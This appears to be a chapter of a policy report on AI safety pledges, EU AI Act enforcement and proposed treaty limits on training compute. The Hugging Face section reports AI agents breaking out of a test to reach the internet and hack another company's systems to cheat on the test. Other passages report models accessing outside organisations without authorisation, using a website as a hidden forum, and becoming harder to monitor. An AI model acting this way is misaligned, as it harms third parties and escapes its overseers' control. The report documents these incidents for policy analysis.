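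## AI companies' safety pledges to governments

The six environmental cases involve promises between states. In AI, many of the most specific promises are from companies to governments. Four sets of pledges made between 2023 and 2026 cover most of the leading developers.

### Four sets of promises

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The signatories promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. The original version covered only models more powerful than any released by July 2023, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It therefore excluded new models that only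 matched GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. In the framework, each company had to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and it promised not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below them.

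President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's term for AI) in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of protection: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

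The Paris declaration followed in November 2026. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have a way to shut down models under their control, even during training. They also agreed to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports six governments and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft therefore made promises to foreign governments in a declaration that their own government had not joined.

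| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 | Paris, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 20 | 6 | 9 or 10 |
| One of the clearer terms | Reward outsiders who report flaws | Publish a framework by February 2025 | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Be able to shut down models |
| Who checks | Nobody | Anyone can see whether a framework exists | The company's own team, its auditor and its board | National authorities and outside evaluators, with no set procedure |
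| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None | None |

The terms with dates are the easiest to check, but they may not demand much. Hiring an auditor makes a model no safer until somebody acts on the findings. By contrast, a tanker's separate ballast tanks prevented pollution once a shipyard had built them.

Companies keep signing new pledges. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed ten more principles in December 2026, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

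### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

The results varied even more between promises than between companies.

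| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 of 16 companies |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Mark or trace AI-generated images and sound | 92% on average |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average |
| Protect model weights | 17% on average |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
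| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

Some of the high scores mean very little. Every company got credit for joining a forum because all 16 belonged to one consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Half of the companies made no image or sound models, so the promise to mark the output of such models hardly applied to them. The other half averaged 84% on that promise, aided by an industry standard that most of them helped run.

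The low scores also need careful interpretation, because the researchers counted only public evidence and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. A company may have good reasons for not describing how it guards its model weights. But three companies published enough to earn two of the three points for security, while 11 earned none.

The scoring was generous in other respects. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual abuse material. The scores therefore measure visible effort better than they measure compliance. They also don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments, so they are weak evidence of the commitments' depth or effectiveness.

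The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum's technical advice may have helped its members comply, but companies that choose to join a safety organisation may also be more likely to comply anyway. The first seven companies to sign scored higher than the eight that signed two months later, at 69% to 45%. Timing is probably not the main reason, because six of those seven belonged to the Forum and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%.

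### Companies from different countries

Of the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, only Cohere in Canada (43%) and Stability AI in Britain (37%) were based outside the United States. They averaged 40%, compared with about 55% for the American companies. But American companies outside the Forum averaged about 41%, so home country seems to explain almost none of the gap.

At the end of 2025, METR, a research group that tests AI models, listed 12 companies with published safety frameworks, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments.

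| Home country | Signatories | With a published framework |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

American companies did best, but the differences within South Korea and the Emirates are more informative. Naver had published a framework and Samsung had not, although both answer to the South Korean government. In the Emirates, the AI company G42 had published one and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded research centre, had not. The capacity of the home state can't explain either difference. It also can't easily explain why none of the three Chinese signatories had published one, since China has plenty of capable officials. Three companies are too few to show whether Chinese politics, commercial priorities or something else was responsible.

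Many months after the deadline, only 60% of these companies had kept even a simple promise that any of them could have met with a few weeks of work. Frameworks published more recently are weaker evidence that companies keep voluntary promises, because a company may now publish one because the law requires it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

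### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published one of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. The company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

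On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed that commitment. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a plan for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models. The risk reports are due every three to six months, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). The policy also contains rules for outside review, recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

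Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company had hoped that the industry would come to agree about the risks, but this had not happened. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited stronger competition and the lack of effective regulation. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

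A hypothetical example shows why a company might keep a shared promise to pause but break one it made alone. The figures are in billions of dollars for a six-month pause.

| | Only this company pauses | All developers pause |
|---|---|---|
| Business it loses | 4 | 1 |
| Value it places on the lower risk | 0.5 | 3 |
| Net cost of pausing (c) | 3.5 | −2 |

Pausing alone costs the company $3.5 billion, so it will break its promise unless the expected penalty is at least that large. If everyone pauses, it gains $2 billion, which gives it a reason to support the agreement. But it might gain more by secretly carrying on while the others pause, so a shared promise would need reliable checks. Downs and colleagues described much the same problem for tariffs, and governments would have to solve it in any international limit on frontier AI.

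The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. They ask why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't.

The critics have a strong point about the original promise. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause commits a company to very little if the company drops it once pausing would put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic's argument about competitors may still be right, but if so, it is a reason not to rely on unilateral promises at all. The company did at least change its policy openly, and regular risk reports could give outsiders information that the old promise did not.

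The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. But because each company sets and revises its own thresholds, nobody else can easily establish a breach. Canada had to give a year's notice before leaving the Kyoto Protocol, whereas Anthropic's new policy took effect on the day the company announced it. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May.

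### Cost, vague wording and missing checks

Lack of capacity explains little of this record. Apple, which came last on the 2023 commitments, is one of the richest companies in the world. It had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, which may explain part of its low score, but IBM and Nvidia had more than a year and scored only about 50%. Capacity may have mattered more for the smaller companies. The government's own capacity may also have mattered for the promise to share information with it, because it needs an office able to receive that information. OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point by agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The other 14 companies did not earn it, although they dealt with the same government.

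The results fit better with the idea that companies are more likely to keep promises that cost them less. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Reporting what the models do badly is less attractive commercially, and even OpenAI did not earn the point for doing so. Anthropic's promise to pause was probably the most expensive, and the company withdrew it. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody has measured what each promise cost each company.

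Some promises were worded so vaguely that they were almost impossible to judge. For example, companies agreed to "empowering trust and safety teams" and "advancing privacy" without saying how much of either would be enough. Even after Wang and colleagues wrote detailed criteria, the two people scoring each company initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores (24%). But vagueness can't fully explain the low scores. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on the commitment to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, although such a scheme is fairly easy to recognise and companies have an obvious reason to advertise one.

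The effect of checks is harder to estimate because the 2023 commitments had none for any company, so researchers can't compare monitored promises with unmonitored ones. The 2026 accord could provide a comparison, since it adds auditors and board committees. Each company hires its own auditor, much as shipowners pay classification societies. But the accord has no equivalent of the insurers and ports that kept uncertified tankers out of business, so a company with a bad audit, or none, can still sell its models.

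Governments can also put pressure on companies outside the accord. Officials reacted quickly in October 2026 after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) attributes this account to a State Department spokesman. Trump's new AI task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of the task force's leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a false public claim about safety might carry some legal risk even though the accord carries none.

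### The accord's first deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the task force and the six companies agreed on a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets it out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
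- By the same date, it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

In the first week of December it was too early to tell whether the companies were on course. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post's account of the meeting, names no auditor and no company that had completed a step. The December deadlines should be easy to meet, because large developers already employ safety researchers and can sign a contract with an auditor in a few weeks. The January standards are harder to predict because the companies are to monitor "critical areas" that nobody has defined, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The timetable has no date for finishing an audit, so all six companies could meet every deadline before any auditor had reported on a model.

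## The EU AI Act: one law, unequal authorities

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, gives companies legal duties backed by regulators and fines, whereas the White House accord leaves them to police themselves. The Act binds all 27 member states, so no government could avoid it by declining to join, as with EU environmental law. It applies without a national law, unlike a directive, but each government still has to name authorities to supervise compliance and give them staff and powers.

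### Who supervises what

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* describes the division of work.

| Supervisor | What it oversees |
|---|---|
| AI Office, part of the European Commission | General-purpose models, applications from the same company as the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines |
| National authorities | Most other AI systems, such as software for hiring or medical care |
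| European Data Protection Supervisor | AI used by EU institutions |

Companies with the most advanced general-purpose models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over the model.

This arrangement requires very little of member states for frontier AI. Malta doesn't need engineers who can test an OpenAI model, just as flag states didn't need marine engineers once classification societies could survey their tankers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) adds that central enforcement avoids a problem with EU data protection law, which 27 national regulators, some of them under-resourced, apply inconsistently. But central enforcement also means that if the AI Office is too weak, no other European regulator can make up for it.

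### Powers and fines

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but for a year the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel them, in three steps that Christoph sets out:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with help from independent experts and access to the source code.
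3. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to act. In the extreme case it can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, and for Alphabet it would exceed €9 billion. For practices that the Act bans, the maximum is €35 million or 7%. Refusing a request for information can itself bring a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

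These fines are large, but how well they deter companies also depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion could save €100 million by skipping a safeguard. The largest possible fine is €600 million, so it deters the company only if the chance of being caught and fined the full amount is above one in six. That chance depends heavily on how many people are looking for violations.

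### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, but most of them didn't supervise frontier models. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, cites a parliamentary answer that over 40 worked in the AI safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit at 36 just before the new enforcement powers began. Politis counts 71 people across the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

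Eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). That would be more than four times the 36 officials. Nobody has shown that 160 is the right number, and some of the think tanks campaign for stricter AI rules.

Approving new posts may not be enough, because the office has struggled to fill the ones it had. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year. The office had attracted strong technical people, including researchers from Oxford and Google, but had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. It has since appointed an adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its work.

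The office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. These channels cost little to run and raise the chance of detection, and the Commission has long relied on complaints to enforce environmental law. They work less well for flaws that only the developer's staff can see, unless an employee reports them.

### Late and punctual governments

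Member states were supposed to notify the Commission of a single contact point for national supervision by 2 August 2025. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Even that count overstates capacity, since a government can name a contact point without giving it any money or inspectors.

Denmark seems to be the clearest case of a capable state that was late. It regularly scores among the best in the EU on the World Bank's Government Effectiveness indicator, the measure used in the air pollution regressions. In August 2026, new transparency rules began requiring chatbots to identify themselves as machines and companies to label deepfakes. Denmark had not yet decided who would supervise these rules, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The chair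 of Denmark's Data Ethics Council said that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

The gap was narrower than it sounds, because in 2025 Denmark had been among the first members to pass a law naming authorities to police the Act's banned practices. A second bill, meant to cover further rules, lapsed with the March 2026 election, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. Belize's wildlife bill had similarly stalled after a change of government. The election doesn't explain why the Danish bill was still unfinished seven months after the original deadline, but a shortage of competent officials is an unlikely reason.

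Czechia scores well below Denmark on the World Bank indicator, yet AI Founders, a Czech site, ranks it among the most advanced countries in central and eastern Europe at implementing the Act. Two countries provide very little evidence, though, especially since the site compares Czechia only with others in its region.

Comparing all 27 member states wouldn't prove much more. Only eight had notified a contact point by March, so at least five of the 13 most capable members were late. High capacity was therefore not enough to ensure that a state met the deadline. It could still have helped, but chance alone would put about four of the eight in the top 13, and six or more there about 8% of the time. Finding six there would be weak evidence that capacity helped, even before allowing for elections, federal systems or how much AI business each country has to supervise.

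### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking skills. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more powerful unreleased model. According to Stan, they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to cheat on the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

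Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing which model was responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI admitted five days later that the agents were its own. OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.

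Several of the weaknesses that the incident exposed came from the law rather than the safety unit's small staff. The AI Office's powers of compulsion did not begin until 2 August, so it could not have ordered OpenAI to do anything in July. The Act also generally exempts tests that a company runs before releasing a model, which made enforcement over the breach unclear, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

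That exemption may not protect OpenAI. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol had been released in Europe, so OpenAI already had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. Herbosch (2026) agrees in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable, but warns that future ones may not be. If neither model had been released, the case for applying the Act would presumably have been weaker, even though the attack on Hugging Face would have been the same.

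The reporting duty is also weak because companies must report serious incidents "without undue delay" but have room to decide what is serious. The Act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. An incident in which an agent probes another company's systems but does no lasting damage may fall outside this definition and still be an important warning.

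OpenAI seems to have read the duty narrowly. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI had filed no incident report on this or on a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. OpenAI said that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw. The management school would blame the vague wording, but a company also has an interest in reading vague wording in its own favour.

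| Weakness | Cause | Would more staff have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office couldn't compel OpenAI to answer in July | Its powers began in August | No |
| The Act may not cover tests before release | The text of the law | No |
| It is unclear which incidents companies must report | The text of the law | A little, by producing clearer guidance |
| The AI Office depends on companies' own accounts | Few technical staff, and little experience of evaluating models | Yes |

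The last row matters most for what happens next. Because the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament have written a letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including claims about computing use and test results (described in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Environmental regulators faced a similar problem with CFC-11 and solved it only because NOAA was already sampling the air.

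### Requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked some of the leading developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

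*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said AI providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient. By late November it was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that newer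 models are harder to monitor.

The office has therefore used the first of its three powers promptly. It is too early to call the lack of fines a failure. When the Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, it opened formal cases within months but fined nobody in the first year. But Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, says enforcement is "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods can't keep up with AI.

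Staffing may not be the only limit on enforcement. The New York Times found that the Commission's leaders had yet to decide whether to regulate more strongly, given the economic and geopolitical downsides of acting alone. The Commission has also pulled back from enforcing EU law before. An early draft of a revision to the Act would have required the AI Office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. Member states' second draft only allowed the Office to do so, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*.

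### Moving the deadline for high-risk systems

National authorities were due to face their main test in August 2026, with the start of rules for high-risk AI, meaning systems whose mistakes can badly harm people, for example in hiring or healthcare. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

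There was a practical case for waiting, because companies lacked agreed technical standards and the bodies that would check their systems weren't ready. But fears about competitiveness had also slowed the Act. The Commission's proposal made the delay depend on when the standards and bodies were in place, whereas the final dates are fixed, so the rules won't start sooner if the standards arrive early. The package loosened the law, but it also gave the AI Office more systems to supervise and banned, from 2 December 2026, AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

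The delay makes the Act's record harder to interpret. The EU changed the terms for every member before anyone could count which ones had failed to meet them, much as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before its failure could be counted. A government that had no working authority in August 2026 but has one by December 2027 will count as ready on time for the high-risk rules, and a later comparison of members could easily miss that it needed the extra 16 months.

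## Proposed international limits on frontier AI and how they would be checked

The EU can fine an American company over a model it sells in Europe, but it can't limit what the United States or China builds at home. That would take an agreement between states, and by December 2026 governments had agreed on very little that anyone could check. But speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at that year's UN General Assembly, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

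### What exists between governments

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must keep their public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). They must also address risks from private companies, but each party chooses how. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that Norway will apply the treaty's principles to companies, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its AI Act. The treaty therefore requires little new of the EU, which had already passed the Act when it signed.

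The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to national security work. It also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it would rarely restrict a frontier model before release.

Each party must report to the others within two years of joining and must give an independent national body the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. The second duty requires substantial state capacity, but it leaves each government supervising itself. Parties settle disputes by negotiation, face no penalty for a breach, and can leave about three months after giving notice.

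The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence was not in force as of October 2026. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. Of the 21 signatories, only the EU had ratified it, and the EU is not a Council of Europe member. The United States signed in 2024 but had not ratified, and China had not signed.

In September 2026, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability levels. The signatories accepted no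 duties that another state could hold them to.

Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among the signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the list published on 21 September, though it remained open. Since most leading developers are American or Chinese, nearly all the signatories could support strict rules with little effect on their own companies. This is another case of the selection effect, so the Call is weak evidence of what the absent states would accept.

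Canada has proposed its own body to regulate AI, a "technology stability" board that Prime Minister Mark Carney discussed with other leaders (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026). His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an AI safety organisation with counterparts in the G7, which does not include China (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December, Solomon was still urging governments to set up the board soon (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

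The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November. The US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Nobody can verify compliance with this agreement because, according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks contained it.

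Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain is also offering other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which would help governments that have no evaluators. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China, which both belong to the G20.

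| | Status | Duties on states | Checks on states | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Signed, not in force | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Own reports and national oversight bodies | None |
| Call for Control | Published | None that bind | None | None |
| Technology Stability Board | Proposed | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| US–China deal | Announced | Limited to AI incidents | None announced | None announced |
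| Manchester Compact | Planned for 2027 | Not yet negotiated | None proposed so far | None proposed so far |

### A treaty that caps training

Researchers have proposed much more demanding agreements. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) analyzes one in which NATO's members and China cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Finke takes the idea of the cap from an earlier draft treaty and focuses on how the agreement would end, leaving the exact threshold and the inspections to other work.

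The usual unit for a threshold is the floating-point operation, a single calculation on a chip. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects proposed thresholds. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose 10²¹ operations, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The EU AI Act also uses 10²⁵ to identify models subject to extra duties.

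These thresholds would require very different amounts of monitoring. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (a round figure for illustration) would reach 10²¹ operations in about 29 days.

| Threshold | Suggested by | Chips needed to reach it in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 1 |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI | 10,000 |

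Inspectors could plausibly watch every site with 10,000 chips, but at the lowest threshold they would have to account for individual chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, which roughly matches the highest threshold in the table.

For declarations and inspections, Finke refers readers to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Their approach has three steps:

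1. Governments declare where their AI chips are. Inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave.
2. Inspectors rule out sites that could not contribute to a large training run.
3. The remaining sites keep a register of what their chips do. Inspectors check the entries until too few unexplained hours remain for a violation.

The third step is to account for how the chips were used. With the same hypothetical chip, a training run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 95% of that time, the remaining 360,000 chip-hours are too few for such a run. If they can confirm only 90%, the remaining 720,000 would be enough for a violation. A small drop in the share they can confirm can therefore make the check inconclusive.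 In practice, the accounting has to cover every relevant site for as long as a training run could last.

The response to a violation is the weakest part of Finke's scenario. The other parties might impose sanctions or take the matter to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. Some researchers have suggested that parties could hold digital keys to one another's AI hardware, so that any of them could halt a violator's work by withholding its key. That would be an enormous penalty, but Finke assumes it won't be available and that the main penalty for a breach will be a damaged reputation. In the two-part test, s would then be small for the states with the most to gain from a breach.

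Scholefield and colleagues prefer a conditional treaty, under which developers could go above the threshold if they passed audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. States would give up less than under a flat ban, but the treaty would rely on tests that are still immature. Britain's institute has said that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe.

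### Leaving the treaty

Finke would keep the cap for a fixed period. A new organisation, set up at the start, would then specify the conditions for raising it. None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveys states the conditions for ending the whole treaty, so there is little precedent to copy. With a fixed end date, developers could spend the final months preparing to expand and lobbying against renewal.

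A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. This provision is meant for a case where a country outside the agreement might buy enough chips to match the cap and begin building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead. Four months' notice is shorter than most of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites require, and a third of what Kyoto and Paris require.

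A short notice period for withdrawal gives the other parties little time to change a government's mind. But Finke argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom, and a state that leaves openly at least warns the others. A withdrawal can be disputed even when the treaty has an exit clause. The UN, for example, does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as legitimate.

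A state's losses from leaving (x in the extended test) would matter more than the notice period. Finke's scenario contains nothing like the ozone treaty's trade limits. If a state would lose only reputation by leaving, Canada's exit from Kyoto is a discouraging precedent, and leaving a cap on AI could be worth far more than the C$14 billion at stake for Canada.

### Which checks are ready

An inspector has to establish that operators use their chips as declared and that there are no large undeclared uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to do this, three of which rely on hardware and three on people. Physical inspections, which Scher and Thiergart emphasise, can support all six.

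| Check | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Could begin immediately, with access |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Ready, but nobody knows how much they would catch |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Little preparation needed, with the same uncertainty |
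| National intelligence | Agencies gather information from people, computers and communications | States already do this, with the same uncertainty |
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but they need research to withstand a hostile state |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | The device compares the data with the declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
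| Power meters and repeated calculations | Inspectors compare power use with the declared work and rerun parts of it | Needs research and a computer that both sides trust |

People and inspections are therefore available now, while most of the verification hardware is not. Scher and Thiergart expect the vast majority of the methods they review to need years of research. The main exception is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, records snapshots of its memory and can control which other chips it connects to. In November 2024, they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, counted from when the work is funded, and then fit it to existing chips.

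Another proposed option is to limit how much data can pass between small groups of chips, leaving enough to answer users' questions but too little to train a large model efficiently across groups. This looks easier to build because it would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. Chips could also report their rough location based on how quickly they respond to servers around the world, though manufacturers would first have to make the chips more secure.

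Secrecy seriously hinders all of these methods, because a government won't let a rival's inspectors copy its best models. Some chips can already run a test that both sides have approved without showing either side the other's secrets, but existing chips may not be secure enough against a major state's intelligence services. Verification can also do harm by slowing innovation or concentrating information and power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests limiting verification to the largest computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware.

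### Whose competence the checks need

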